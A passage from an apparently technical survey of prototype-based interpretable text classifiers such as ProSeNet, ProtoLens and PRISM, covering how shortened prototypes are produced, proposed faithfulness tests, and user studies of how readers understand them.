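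SESM was more accurate than ProSeNet on heartbeats (98.2% against 97.8%), proteins (52.6% against 48.9%) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (80.3% against 74.1%). It was slightly less accurate on two-class Yelp reviews (94.9% against 95.7%). Zhang and colleagues based their ProSeNet on rgmyr's implementation, which has no beam search, so these figures don't compare SESM with shortened prototypes. They left out SCNpro because its code wasn't public.

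### Sentences in ProtoryNet, spans in ProtoLens

ProtoryNet, by Hong and colleagues, matches each sentence of a review to the most similar prototype and passes the sequence of matches to a recurrent network, which predicts the class. A ten-sentence review becomes a sequence of ten prototypes, which shows how the customer's opinion changes. However, because the prediction comes from a recurrent network, a reader can no longer calculate it by multiplying activations by weights and adding them up.

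ProtoryNet's prototypes are sentences from the training text, so their length depends on whoever wrote it. A sentence is natural to read and needs no cutting, but it can be 40 words long or express two opposite opinions.

Wei and Zhu (2025), in *ProtoLens*, divide sentences further. For each prototype, their model looks for the most relevant span of the input, an unbroken run of words whose length can vary. It works as follows:

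1. Divide the input into short runs of n words, and embed each run.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of each run to the prototype, which gives a profile of similarities along the text.
3. Pass this profile to a small network, which describes it as a mixture of bell curves, each with a centre μ, a width σ and a weight.
4. Take the curve with the largest weight, and select the text from μ − σ to μ + σ.
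5. Encode the selected span separately, and compare it with the prototype.

For instance, if the chosen curve is centred on the 12th run and has a width of 3, the span covers the 9th to 15th runs. A logistic regression then combines the similarities for all prototypes into a prediction. In one film review, the model matched the span "some great actors playing these characters" to a prototype about good acting, with a similarity of 0.73 and a weight of 0.93.

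Training determines the width σ, and the loss contains no term that favours short spans. The developer chooses n (five worked best) but can't directly limit the length of the result.

The short spans come from the input, but the prototypes represent complete training sentences. During training, the model repeatedly finds the three sentences most similar to each prototype in a set of representative candidates and moves the prototype towards the average of their embeddings. If the prototype is already within a set distance of that average, it moves approximately onto it, so its vector doesn't match that of any single sentence. For example, if the three embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to one another, each would have a similarity of 0.89 to their average.

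Removing this soft alignment lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points on five datasets, including from 90.3% to 88.6% on film reviews. In Proto-Trex's sentence-level models, by contrast, projection lowered accuracy. The results may differ because ProtoLens adjusts its prototypes throughout training, so the rest of the network can adapt, and because it doesn't require an exact match with any one sentence.

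Wei and Zhu also report that ProtoLens was more accurate than ProtoryNet and ProSeNet on all seven of their datasets. On Yelp reviews, ProtoLens reached 96.2%, ProtoryNet 94.1% and ProSeNet 93.2%. Much of its accuracy probably comes from its encoder, MPNet, a pre-trained language model that scored 95.0% on the same reviews without prototypes. Still, the result shows that selecting spans doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

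*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) returns to whole sentences as prototypes. Its system, ProtoSurE, trains a separate prototype model to imitate a large language model, then uses the prototype model to explain the language model's classifications. The sentences it displays come from the prototype model, so how well they explain the language model's decisions depends on how closely the two models match.

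### PRISM's prototypes for single tokens

The models above classify complete texts. PRISM, from the company Guide Labs and Harvard University, uses prototypes in models that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The announcement, *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, December 2025), describes a prototype as a learned pattern that represents a cluster of similar training examples. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain the full method in *Prototype Language Models*. They trained models of 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens, far more than any of the classifiers.

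PRISM compares hidden states instead of pieces of text. The hidden state z is the vector that a transformer computes at the current position, from the current token and everything before it, in order to predict the next token. PRISM calculates the cosine similarity of z to every prototype, sets negative values to zero and keeps the k highest as activations aᵢ. The weighted prototypes approximate the hidden state, and a residual r covers the remainder:

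z = r + Σ aᵢ · pᵢ

The model's output layer W scores every possible next token, and each prototype pᵢ adds aᵢ · Wpᵢ to those scores. In the largest model, 32 of 16,384 prototypes are active at each position.

Two training penalties tie the prototypes to the data. One pulls each prototype towards the nearest hidden state in the current batch, and the other pulls each hidden state towards its nearest prototype. In a small model trained on children's stories, these penalties raised the average similarity between prototypes and their nearest hidden states from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. Without the penalties, the model would still have learned useful directions, but most would not have matched any particular training text.

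Ley and colleagues left out projection because a training text contains only one next token at each position, while the hidden state there represents a range of plausible ones. They therefore treat a prototype as the centre of a cluster and don't require it to equal any single example.

Readers see each prototype as a card with a short label written by a language model, some training contexts in which the prototype is highly active, and the tokens it favours most. One card, labelled "psychological concepts", shows contexts that end in "build a sense of" and "in each student a sense of". Its favoured tokens include "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". The tokens follow exactly from the prototype vector and the output layer, whereas the contexts are just examples that lie near the prototype.

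The contexts on these cards are short extracts, but PRISM does not search for the shortest context that keeps the hidden state near the prototype. The models read up to 1,024 tokens, so words before the extract may have affected the match. This resembles display-only shortening. A developer could check an extract by running the model on it alone and measuring how similar the final hidden state is to the prototype. To find a short context that passes a similarity threshold, the developer could remove tokens from the beginning one at a time, which takes at most 1,023 further runs per context.

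The prototypes also don't account for the whole prediction. In the model trained on stories, removing the residual raised the loss by 0.64. That is much less than the 8.08 from removing the prototypes, but it is still large for a model whose total loss is 1.25.

PRISM's accuracy on standard language tests was close to that of ordinary models. With 1.6 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, it averaged 48.95% when trained on one corpus, compared with 48.89% for an ordinary model, and 47.32% when trained on another, compared with 49.67%.

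### Short text and exact comparison

The table compares the models with ProSeNet. "Exact" means that the network compares inputs with the displayed text and nothing else.

| Model | Unit | What sets the length | Gaps | Is the displayed text exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet with beam search | Part of a training sequence | The search, without a limit | Yes | Yes, immediately after write-back |
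| SCNpro | Segment | The developer, through the filter width | No | Yes, after projection |
| Proto-Trex, word level | k word embeddings | The developer, through k | Regular with dilation, free with attention | No, it is a neighbour and its embeddings depend on hidden context |
| SESM | Selected part of the input | Training, under a length penalty | Yes | No, it has no stored prototypes, and hidden words affect the weights |
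| ProtoryNet | Sentence | The writer of the text | No | Only if the prototype equals a sentence's embedding |
| ProtoLens | Span of the input, compared with a sentence-level prototype | Training, without a length penalty | No | The span is, but the prototype is close to an average of three sentences |
| PRISM | Hidden state at one token | No limit below the 1,024-token context | No | No, the extracts are neighbours without their full context |

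Only SCNpro both lets the developer set the length of a prototype and displays text that matches the prototype exactly. It does this with an encoder that processes only a few words at a time. The models with pre-trained transformers capture context much better, but the text they display matches the prototype only approximately.

ProtoLens comes closest to combining the two, because it already encodes each span of the input separately. A developer could do the same for the training texts and project each prototype onto the nearest span of at most five words. A 25-word review has 115 such spans, so a training set of 63,600 reviews would need about 7.3 million encoder runs, but the same encodings could be used for all prototypes. The reader would then see a phrase that a customer wrote, and the network would use exactly that phrase. Accuracy could drop substantially, though, as it did when Proto-Trex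 projected its prototypes for toxic comments.

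## Testing whether a shortened prototype reflects the model's computation

Even if a network compares its inputs with exactly the phrase it displays, readers may misunderstand what it matched. To judge a shortened prototype, a developer needs to know whether the network computes with the displayed text and which parts of that text affect the result.

### The displayed text and the vector in use

Write-back sets p = r(s), so the displayed text matches the vector in use until further training changes the encoder or the prototype vector. Retraining only the final layer preserves this match because r(s) doesn't depend on the class weights.

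Display-only shortening leaves a gap:

g = ‖r(s) − p‖

Measuring the gap takes one encoder run per prototype. ProSeNet and the two forms of Proto-Trex compare as follows:

| Model | What happens to the prototype vector | Gap g |
|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet | Projection sets it to r(s) every four epochs | 0 after each projection, then grows as training continues |
| Proto-Trex, sentence level | Pruning apparently sets it to r(s), and afterwards only the final layer trains | Probably 0 |
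| Proto-Trex, word level | It stays where training left it | Unknown |

In the word-level version, the gap g has two sources. The learned vector p differs from v, the embedding of the nearest words in the training data. The embedding v differs from r(s) because the transformer calculated v from the whole review, while the reader sees only four words of it. By the triangle inequality, g is at most ‖r(s) − v‖ + ‖v − p‖, but Friedrich and colleagues do not report either distance.

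The gap could matter a lot because word-level prototypes have large weights. For the input about "good food and kind service", the strongest word-level prototype has a similarity of 0.43 and a weight of 17.13, so it contributes 7.37. If the similarity of the displayed words alone differed from 0.43 by 0.1, that contribution would change by 1.7, or almost a quarter.

### What an exact match leaves open

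A gap of zero shows which text produces the vector, but not which features of that text make a particular input similar to it.

In the toy encoder from the earlier examples, "good slow" has the embedding (0.9, −0.8). Suppose write-back has made this the prototype. The input "slow" is at a distance of 0.9 from it and has an activation of 0.44, while the input "good" is at a distance of 0.8 and has an activation of 0.53. The explanation shows the same two words with similar scores for both inputs, although the first shares only the complaint with the prototype and the second only the praise. Deleting "good" from the prototype would raise the first input's activation to 1 and lower the second's to 0.23.

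The same uncertainty affects ProSeNet's published prototypes. One negative prototype comes from a review about good pizza and slow delivery, and its shortened version keeps "pizza is good but", "wo n't", "slow" and "not". One of the prototype's nearest neighbours (activation 0.76) is a review that calls the service exceptional but the food bland. Ming and colleagues conclude that the prototype captures a change of sentiment after "but".

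That is plausible, but they highlighted the shared patterns by hand. They also point out that the network compares texts through a learned distance, not by matching words. If "but" is responsible, removing it from the prototype should lower the neighbour's activation more than removing "pizza" does. They don't report this comparison.

### Four tests for a shortened exemplar

The four tests below compare the whole exemplar x with its shortened version s. If the shortened version is only for display, the network still uses its own vector p, so p should replace r(x) in the first three tests. The formulas use ProSeNet's activation, a(e, v) = exp(−‖e − v‖²), where e is an input embedding and v is a prototype vector.

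The distance test measures how far shortening moved the embedding:

D = ‖r(s) − r(x)‖

A small D guarantees that no input's activation changes much, by the bound derived earlier. A developer can judge whether D is small by comparing it with the distances between different prototypes. ProSeNet's training penalises pairs of prototypes closer than 1.0 or 2.0, depending on the experiment, so a D of 0.5 would be half or a quarter of that threshold.

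A small D doesn't show that the search kept the right words. If random cuts of the same length also give a D of about 0.3, a result of 0.3 isn't evidence that the search chose well. ProSeNet's search also minimises the distance to p rather than to r(x), so the whole and shortened exemplars could each lie 0.3 from p on opposite sides and be 0.6 apart.

The activation test measures how much the prototype's response changes on held-out inputs, which the network didn't see in training:

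A = (1/n) Σₜ |a(eₜ, r(s)) − a(eₜ, r(x))|

Here e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of the held-out inputs. A low value of A means that the two versions respond similarly to data of this kind on average. But the average can hide large changes, because most inputs lie far from any given prototype and have activations near zero. If the activation changes by 0.3 on 50 out of 1,000 inputs and stays the same on the rest, A is only 0.015. A developer should therefore also report the largest change and the average over inputs that noticeably activate the prototype.

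A shortened prototype can do badly on the distance test even if its activations rank inputs in the same order as the original's. Suppose shortening moves the prototype by 0.5 in a direction in which the inputs and the original prototype don't differ. Every squared distance then grows by 0.25, and every activation falls to 78% of its old value. The ranking stays the same, and increasing the prototype's weight in the final layer by 28% would restore its old contributions.

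The prediction test substitutes the shortened version and counts how often the predicted class stays the same:

Q = (1/n) Σₜ 1[ŷₜ(s) = ŷₜ(x)]

The bracket is 1 if the two predictions for input t agree and 0 if they differ. The class weights must stay fixed, since retraining them could compensate for a bad cut.

Q is more informative than a comparison of accuracies. Pruning left Proto-Trex's accuracy on restaurant reviews unchanged, but accuracy would also have stayed the same if pruning had corrected 100 errors in a test set of 30,000 reviews and introduced 100 others. Q would then have been 99.3%, because 200 predictions would have changed.

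Even a Q near 100% may mean only that the prototype has little influence, like the one pruned in that experiment. A useful report would compare Q for the shortened exemplar with Q for a network without the prototype. Predictions can also stay the same while the contributions behind them change, as they did in Proto-Trex, so the prediction test can't replace the activation test.

The word-removal test examines whether the kept words matter more than the deleted ones. For each word w in the whole exemplar, it measures how much an input's activation changes when only that word is missing:

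Δ(w) = |a(e, r(x∖w)) − a(e, r(x))|

The expression x∖w means the exemplar without w. Removing kept and deleted words from the same full text makes the comparison fair, because a word usually has more influence in a short text than in a long one.

The table shows the test on "the pizza is good but slow", with "good slow" as the input. The activation for the full sentence is 0.990.

| Word removed | Activation without it | Change Δ |
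|---|---|---|
| good | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| slow | 0.613 | 0.377 |
| pizza | 0.951 | 0.039 |
| is | 0.961 | 0.029 |
| but | 0.961 | 0.029 |
| the | 0.980 | 0.010 |

The version "good but slow" passes on average, with a mean change of 0.319 for the kept words and 0.026 for the deleted ones. ProSeNet's distance-only search instead returned "the is good but slow", which also passes on average, with mean changes of 0.199 and 0.039. However, the search kept "the" and deleted "pizza", which has four times as much influence. Developers should therefore check the change for each word as well as the averages.

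The test can also reject a good cut. Shortening the earlier review "not bad, food lovely" to "food lovely" leaves its embedding unchanged. For an input with that embedding, deleting "not" or "bad" alone changes the activation by 0.473, while deleting "food" or "lovely" alone changes it by 0.221. The cut words therefore look about twice as important as the kept ones, even though removing "not" and "bad" together has no effect. The other tests avoid this error because they remove the cut words together.

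Passing the test shows that the kept words influence the match for the inputs tested, but not that the network uses their ordinary meaning. For example, an encoder could respond to "slow" because complaints about delivery often contain it, and respond the same way to a recipe for slow-cooked lamb.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers have a related pair of measures for explanations that highlight part of an input. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages, called rationales, that support the correct answer. The texts range from film reviews to reports of clinical trials. The benchmark has measures for rationales that a model selects itself.

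Let m(x) be the model's probability for its predicted class on input x, and let R be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖R)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(R)

Comprehensiveness is the confidence the model loses when the rationale is removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the confidence it loses when given only the rationale, so a low value is good. For example, if a model is 90% confident that a text is a complaint, 35% confident without the rationale and 85% confident with the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. Sufficiency is negative if the rest of the text lowers the model's confidence.

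DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they don't claim that these measures are the best. They also warn that agreement with human rationales shows only that an explanation is plausible, because the model may have relied on something else.

Friedrich and colleagues used both measures on Proto-Trex with film reviews, but they removed or kept the passages that people had marked. Comprehensiveness was 0.22 and sufficiency was −0.08 for the sentence-level version with SBERT, compared with 0.12 and 0.02 for the word-level version with GPT-2. This suggests that the classifiers use passages that people also consider important. The scores don't test the prototypes, since a classifier without prototypes could produce the same ones.

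They then removed the most important prototype for each test review and measured accuracy:

| Version of Proto-Trex | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 80.05% | 69.66% |
| SBERT, after user edits | 80.24% | 70.76% |
| GPT-2 | 84.57% | 49.91% |
| GPT-2, after user edits | 84.80% | 55.74% |

With GPT-2, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing between two classes, so the predictions depend on the strongest prototype. Friedrich and colleagues add that prototypes are already short, so removing a whole one is similar to removing the rationale in the explanation.

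The drop in accuracy doesn't show that the displayed words reflect the model's computation. Removing a prototype deletes its vector's contribution to the class scores but doesn't change the words in the exemplar, so accuracy would have fallen by the same amount if the display had paired that vector with an unrelated sentence. This objection is most serious for the GPT-2 version, because its displayed words are only neighbours of the vector the model uses.

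### Proto-lm's version of the measures

*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to whole prototypes. Its network adds a prototype layer to language models such as BERT, RoBERTa and BART. An attention layer gives each token a weight αₜ, and the network compares the weighted sum of the token embeddings, Σ αₜhₜ, with its prototypes.

To remove prototypes, they set the corresponding weights in the final layer to zero. If z(P) is the predicted class's score with all prototypes and K is the k% of prototypes most similar to the input, then

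Comp = [z(P) − z(P∖K)] / z(P)

Suff = [z(P) − z(K)] / z(P)

Xie and colleagues tried k = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% on four datasets. Even 1% is ten prototypes in the 1,000-prototype networks they used. Comprehensiveness generally rose as they removed more of the most similar prototypes, and sufficiency fell as they kept more of them. Removing the least similar prototypes changed the score little, but keeping only those lowered it a lot. They take these trends as evidence that the prototypes are faithful to the model's decisions.

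However, the two measures contain the same information if they are calculated from class scores, as the printed formulas specify. Each score is a weighted sum of similarities, so z(P) = z(K) + z(P∖K). The formulas then give Comp = z(K)/z(P) and Suff = z(P∖K)/z(P), which always add up to 1. In ProSeNet's explanation of the pizza review, for example, the stronger of the two prototypes contributes 1.45 of the 1.78 points in the negative score, so its comprehensiveness is 0.81 and its sufficiency is 0.19.

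All the reported trends then show one thing, that the most similar prototypes supply most of the predicted class's score. This is informative because Xie and colleagues ranked prototypes by similarity, without their weights, so a highly similar prototype could have contributed little or even counted against the class. But the finding applies only to the prototypes' vectors, not to their texts.

A prototype's text is less closely tied to its vector in proto-lm than in ProSeNet. The projection formula labels each prototype with the nearest training text of its class but, as printed, leaves the prototype's vector unchanged. Xie and colleagues found that many prototypes could share the same text, especially when training pulled more prototypes towards each example. The shared text can't match all of those prototypes exactly unless their vectors are identical.

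Proto-lm also shades the words in a prototype by their attention weights αₜ. The experiment removes or keeps whole prototypes, so it doesn't test whether the shaded words matter more than the others. DeYoung and colleagues cite several studies in which attention weights didn't explain predictions faithfully, probably because encoders mix information from all the words into each embedding. The embedding of a darkly shaded "slow" may therefore contain information from an unshaded "not".

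A developer could apply both measures to the words inside one prototype by replacing the model's confidence with the activation for an input e:

word comprehensiveness = a(e, r(x)) − a(e, r(x∖s))

word sufficiency = a(e, r(x)) − a(e, r(s))

For the input "good slow" and the exemplar "the pizza is good but slow", keeping only "good but slow" lowers the activation from 0.990 to 0.914, so word sufficiency is 0.076. The deleted words, "the pizza is", have an activation of 0.164 by themselves, so word comprehensiveness is 0.826. The kept words alone therefore produce nearly all of the original activation. The two values don't have to add up to a fixed total, because the activation isn't a sum of separate contributions from words.

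### Text unlike the training data

All tests that delete words share a weakness, because they give the model text unlike its training data. ProSeNet's encoder, for example, learns from complete reviews, so its embedding of "slow service greasy bland ever go back" may reflect accidents of training more than anything it learned about restaurants.

Hase and colleagues argue that explanations that remove parts of an input can mislead readers. They imagine a model that learns the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with a mask token, a special symbol that never appeared in the training data. The model must still produce a probability for that token, but because no data determined it, the probability depends on the random starting weights and the settings the developer chose. Readers will misread this result because they expect an explanation to reflect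 what the model learned.

Hase and colleagues argue that, for a given trained model, the removed words did cause the change in confidence. Similarly, after write-back ProSeNet does compare inputs with the embedding of the odd text, and an exact match remains exact. The uncertainty is about why the search kept "greasy". The network may have learned to associate grease with bad reviews, or deleting the word may have happened to shift an unfamiliar text in the wrong direction.

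The search makes such accidents more likely to matter because it keeps the nearest of hundreds of unnatural texts. SCNpro largely avoids this problem because its filters process only runs of three to five words, both during training and afterwards.

Hase and colleagues measured how different ways of removing words affect accuracy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, with ten random seeds each, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Deleting tokens, as ProSeNet does, lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking the model's attention to them. Blocking attention keeps the remaining words in their original positions, so the developer of a transformer-based prototype network could block attention to the deleted words and show the reader blanks in their place. This would describe the encoder's input quite accurately.

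Their main remedy is Counterfactual Training. For every input in a training batch, the developer adds a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, so that texts with missing words are no longer new to the model. This doubles the number of inputs in each batch and lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets. But accuracy on inputs with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between ways of removing words almost disappeared.

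Explanations often scored worse after this training, which suggests that unnatural inputs had inflated the earlier scores. This happened even with a simple method that draws random selections of words and keeps the best one. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the model's confidence was originally 1.5 points higher on the best selections than on the full input. After Counterfactual Training, it was 15.4 points lower. On a set of yes/no questions, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points.

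Training the encoder on incomplete reviews could affect ProSeNet's search in the same way. A shortened text would presumably need to keep more of the important words to stay near its prototype, so the reduction in length might be less than 25%. This prediction comes from the results on inputs, not from measurements on prototypes.

Applying the remedy to prototypes would take some care. ProSeNet's shortened reviews keep about 75% of their words on average and its shortened proteins about 48% of their amino acids, so random copies that keep only 5% or 10% would train the encoder on cuts that rarely occur. Each copy also keeps the label of the original, so if the training includes "ever go back" as a copy of a negative review, the encoder learns to treat those words as negative. Its response to them then comes from training data rather than chance, but it still conflicts with what the words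 mean to a reader.

Training a separate model on incomplete texts would avoid the loss of accuracy in the original model, but Hase and colleagues object that the separate model may not show what the original relies on. They also acknowledge that Counterfactual Training is not guaranteed to remove the influence of random seeds.

One useful check would be to train the network several times with different random seeds and run the search on the same 50 reviews in each network, starting with a prototype set to each review's full embedding. The vectors from different networks aren't comparable, so a developer would compare the lists of kept words. If the search keeps "slow" and "greasy" from a review in one network but "loud" and "probably" from the same review in another, the selection depends heavily on chance.

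### Prototypes left out of the explanation

Even an accurate shortened prototype explains only its own contribution to the class score, and explanations usually show only the few prototypes that contribute most.

ProSeNet's published explanation of a positive review shows how much can be missing. The review praises a restaurant's food, cleanliness, staff and atmosphere, and the network gives the positive class a probability of 1.00. The explanation displays three prototypes:

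| Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| 0.68 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 2.82 | 1.41 |

These contributions add up to 3.61. Even if the negative score were zero, a positive score of 3.61 would give a probability of only 0.97. For the probability to round to 1.00, the positive score must exceed the negative score by at least 5.29. Since ProSeNet's scores can't fall below zero, the positive score must itself be at least 5.29. Prototypes that the reader doesn't see must therefore contribute at least 1.68 points, or about a third of the positive score.

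Proto-Trex omits less because it has only ten prototypes, five for each class. Its explanation of the review about "good food and kind service" shows four of the five positive prototypes, which contribute 8.77 in total. The fifth can't contribute more than the weakest one shown, which contributes 0.92. If the negative prototypes add nothing to the positive class, the explanation covers at least 90% of the positive score. It still shows none of the evidence for the negative class.

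Omission and display-only shortening can be measured together. Let ẑ(c) be the score that someone would calculate from the displayed texts, using their own embeddings r(sᵢ). The error is

z(c) − ẑ(c) = Σ W(c, i) · aᵢ over prototypes not shown + Σ W(c, i) · [aᵢ − a(e, r(sᵢ))] over prototypes shown

Write-back makes the second sum zero but doesn't affect the first. An interface could show what share of the score the displayed prototypes account for, and do the same for the closest rival class. These shares are much weaker evidence than a provably sufficient explanation, but computing them takes only a few additions.

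*Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) describes a conflict between simple and complete explanations. The method feeds a trained language model's embeddings to a simpler classifier, such as one in which the k nearest training examples vote. If the classifier uses n examples for a prediction and the explanation shows m of them, the explanation is completely faithful to the classifier only when m = n. Even then, it doesn't explain the original language model, whose prediction may be different.

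Showing fewer examples can even lead a reader to expect the opposite prediction. Suppose a model predicts by majority vote among nine neighbours, five positive and four negative. The prediction is positive, but if two of the nearest three are negative, a reader who sees only those three would expect a negative one.

Su and colleagues distinguish three combinations, and each has a counterpart in how a method treats the words of a prototype:

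| What the model uses | What the reader sees | What it sacrifices | Counterpart for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant examples | All of them | Simplicity | Whole exemplar |
| All relevant examples | Some of them | Faithfulness | Display-only shortening |
| Some examples | The same ones | Performance | Write-back |

Write-back's sacrifice may be small, since Ming and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy.

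Su and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of examples, which ignores their length. A reader willing to read 50 words can see two whole reviews of 25 words each or ten phrases of five words each, and the ten phrases may cover much more of the class score. Shortening can therefore make an explanation more complete if each phrase accurately represents its prototype and the developer uses the saved space to show more prototypes.

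### Measurements that are still missing

Ming and colleagues report average lengths for ProSeNet's shortened prototypes and an unchanged accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues also show one explanation before and after pruning, which amounts to an activation test on a single input. Neither paper reports the distances between the embeddings of whole and shortened prototypes, how well their activations or predictions agree on held-out inputs, or the effect of removing the kept words and the deleted words. Xie and colleagues don't shorten their prototypes.

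The prototype research from 2025 and 2026 discussed earlier uses stricter tests, but for larger units. The PRISM experiments remove either all the prototypes or everything except the prototypes from a language model. Abductive latent explanations prove that a list of activations or distances guarantees an image classifier's prediction. Neither method compares the words a shortened text keeps with the words it loses.

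The missing tests would take little computation for ProSeNet's restaurant model. A program would encode each of the roughly 21,200 test reviews once. For each of the 100 prototypes, it would also encode the whole exemplar, the shortened one, up to 25 versions with one word removed, and perhaps 20 random cuts of the same length. The total is about 25,900 encoder runs, roughly a sixth of the upper limit for the beam search itself. Checking whether the kept words depend on the random seed would take more computation, because it requires training the network again.

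## What people understand from shortened prototypes

Calculations can show whether a shortened prototype matches what the network computes, but finding out whether it helps a reader takes experiments with people. The answer depends on what "helps" means. A shortened text can help by being quick to read, grammatical and true to what the customer meant. It can also help by letting a reader predict which new reviews will activate the prototype.

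A prototype's length, grammar and clarity don't always indicate whether readers can predict which inputs will activate it. ProSeNet's "slow service greasy bland ever go back" is ungrammatical, but a reader could still correctly guess that complaints about slow waiters will activate it. SCNpro's "was awesome !" is short and clear, but few readers would expect it to match a complaint.

### ProSeNet's study on Mechanical Turk

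Ming and colleagues tested their restaurant model on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The participants had no expertise in machine learning. Each question showed a customer review and asked which of three prototypes expressed the most similar sentiment. One was the prototype with the highest activation, which served as the model's answer. The other two were chosen at random from the remaining prototypes, and participants could also choose "None of the above".

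The study had 70 questions in four questionnaires, with 20 responses to each questionnaire. Ming and colleagues removed responses that failed more than one of three quality checks, such as a repeated question with its options in a different order. This left an average of 12.5 valid answers per question. They counted the option with the most votes as correct. Before calculating human accuracy, they also excluded responses that agreed with the majority less than half the time.

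They then used the results to improve the model. When the model's answer lost the vote, they looked at the validation reviews closest to the prototype it had proposed. If those reviews differed in sentiment, they deleted the prototype. If the reviews agreed but the prototype's text was misleading, they replaced it with one of the reviews. They replaced 13 of the 80 prototypes and deleted 5, retrained the model, and repeated the study with an average of 12.3 valid answers per question. The model's accuracy at classifying reviews rose by only 0.1%.

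| | Model's choice matched the majority | Participants matched the majority | "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 61.8% | 66.7% | 13.1% |
| After the update | 68.2% | 69.8% | 13.1% |

The accuracies leave out questions for which "None of the above" won the vote, so a random choice among the three prototypes would match the majority a third of the time. The model did much better than that, and nearly as well as a typical participant. But participants agreed with the majority only about two thirds of the time. This figure overestimates their agreement, because each participant's own vote counted towards the majority and Ming and colleagues had excluded the people who disagreed with the majority most.

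The improvement after the update is uncertain. Ming and colleagues say that the model's accuracy "increased significantly", but they don't report a statistical test. If 13.1% is the share of questions that "None of the above" won, about 61 questions counted in each round, and the rise from 61.8% to 68.2% amounts to four questions. The difference between the two rounds then has a standard error of about 8.6 percentage points, so a rise of 6.4 points could easily be chance.

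The update may also have made some prototypes longer. ProSeNet searches for shorter text during projection, a step it skips in this kind of retraining. Ming and colleagues don't mention shortening the replacements in any other way. If the replacements were complete reviews, some of the improvement may come from undoing the shortening.

The study can't show how shortening affects readers, because participants always saw the complete review, with the words kept by the search printed in capitals. In the published sample question, one option praises a fabulous place, outstanding food and a delightful owner, but only "the was and was highly recommend" is in capitals. A participant who chose this option probably relied on "outstanding" and "delightful", which the search had deleted. No group saw the kept words alone or unshortened prototypes without capitals.

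Participants also didn't have to predict the model's behaviour, only to pick the option with similar sentiment. Some questions must have been easy. If half of the 80 prototypes were positive, both random options would have the opposite sentiment to the model's answer in about a quarter of the questions, and a participant could find that answer just by telling praise from complaint.

### Sentences instead of whole reviews

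*Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectories* (Hong, Wang and Baek, 2023), the journal version of the ProtoryNet paper, compared ProtoryNet's sentence-length prototypes with ProSeNet's review-length ones in a survey of 111 people. Of these, 42 described themselves as non-technical. The technical participants had at least a master's degree and advanced knowledge of recurrent networks.

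The survey used the same type of question as the ProSeNet study, with ten questions for each model. Participants agreed with ProtoryNet's choice of prototype significantly more often than with ProSeNet's, and technical and non-technical people did about equally well. When they rated how easy it was to choose, on a scale from 1 to 5, participants generally found ProtoryNet easier.

Another part of the survey came closer to testing whether people understood the model's behaviour. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the two models, explained how it worked, and showed three wrong predictions. Participants had to identify the badly matched prototype that had caused each error. Although shorter units made matches easier for everyone to recognise, only technical participants were clearly better at finding errors with ProtoryNet than with ProSeNet. The difference for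 non-technical participants wasn't significant.

The two models differ in more than prototype length. ProtoryNet compares one sentence with another, so its input is shorter too. The encoders also differ, and a better encoder could find more convincing matches at any length. Hong and colleagues don't say whether they ran ProSeNet's search for shorter text. ProtoryNet's prototypes are also complete sentences that someone wrote, so the survey supports using short grammatical units as prototypes but can't show how well people understand words cut out of a longer text.

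A second survey tested whole explanations. Participants saw a review and chose which of four sequences of prototypes ProtoryNet had matched to its sentences. Hong and colleagues kept the answers of 37 people, who each answered four questions about a model with either 15 or 100 prototypes. Average accuracy was around 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers suggest that this task is harder than choosing a single prototype because people have to understand several at once.

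Some of ProtoryNet's matches would confuse readers. One of the four reviews contains the sentence "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it". The model with 15 prototypes matches it to a prototype in which a customer would rather go somewhere with good service "to spend that kind of money". Both sentences are short, grammatical and about price, but they express opposite opinions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that users may not understand why the network treats two sentences as similar, since it compares only their embeddings.

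Understanding each prototype isn't enough to predict the final class either. In another example, a customer complains about an under-seasoned shrimp boil and then praises the service. ProtoryNet matches the first sentence to a complaint about overcooked burgers and the second to "I love this place", and wrongly classifies the review as positive. A reader would have to know that the recurrent network classifies a complaint followed by praise as positive to predict this.

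Wei and Zhu describe ProtoLens's explanations as more intuitive and user-friendly, but they support this with case studies and report no user study. One of their cases suggests that a span can be misread without the rest of the review. The explanation of a negative prediction includes the span "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours", which Wei and Zhu interpret as frustration. A reader who saw only the span could just as well think the reviewer couldn't stop watching.

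### When only a few words are left

Experiments on model inputs show how far a text can shrink before people can no longer use it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced input reduction, which deletes words from an input for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They define the importance of a word xᵢ as the confidence that the model loses without it:

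g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

Here f(y | x) is the model's probability for its original prediction y. Each step uses gradients to find the least important word and deletes it, which avoids running the model once per word. To find the shortest possible texts, Feng and colleagues added a beam search with up to five candidates.

Input reduction can leave only uninformative words. In one example, a model is given a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on ?". When input reduction shortens the question to the word "did", the model still gives the correct answer, and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91.

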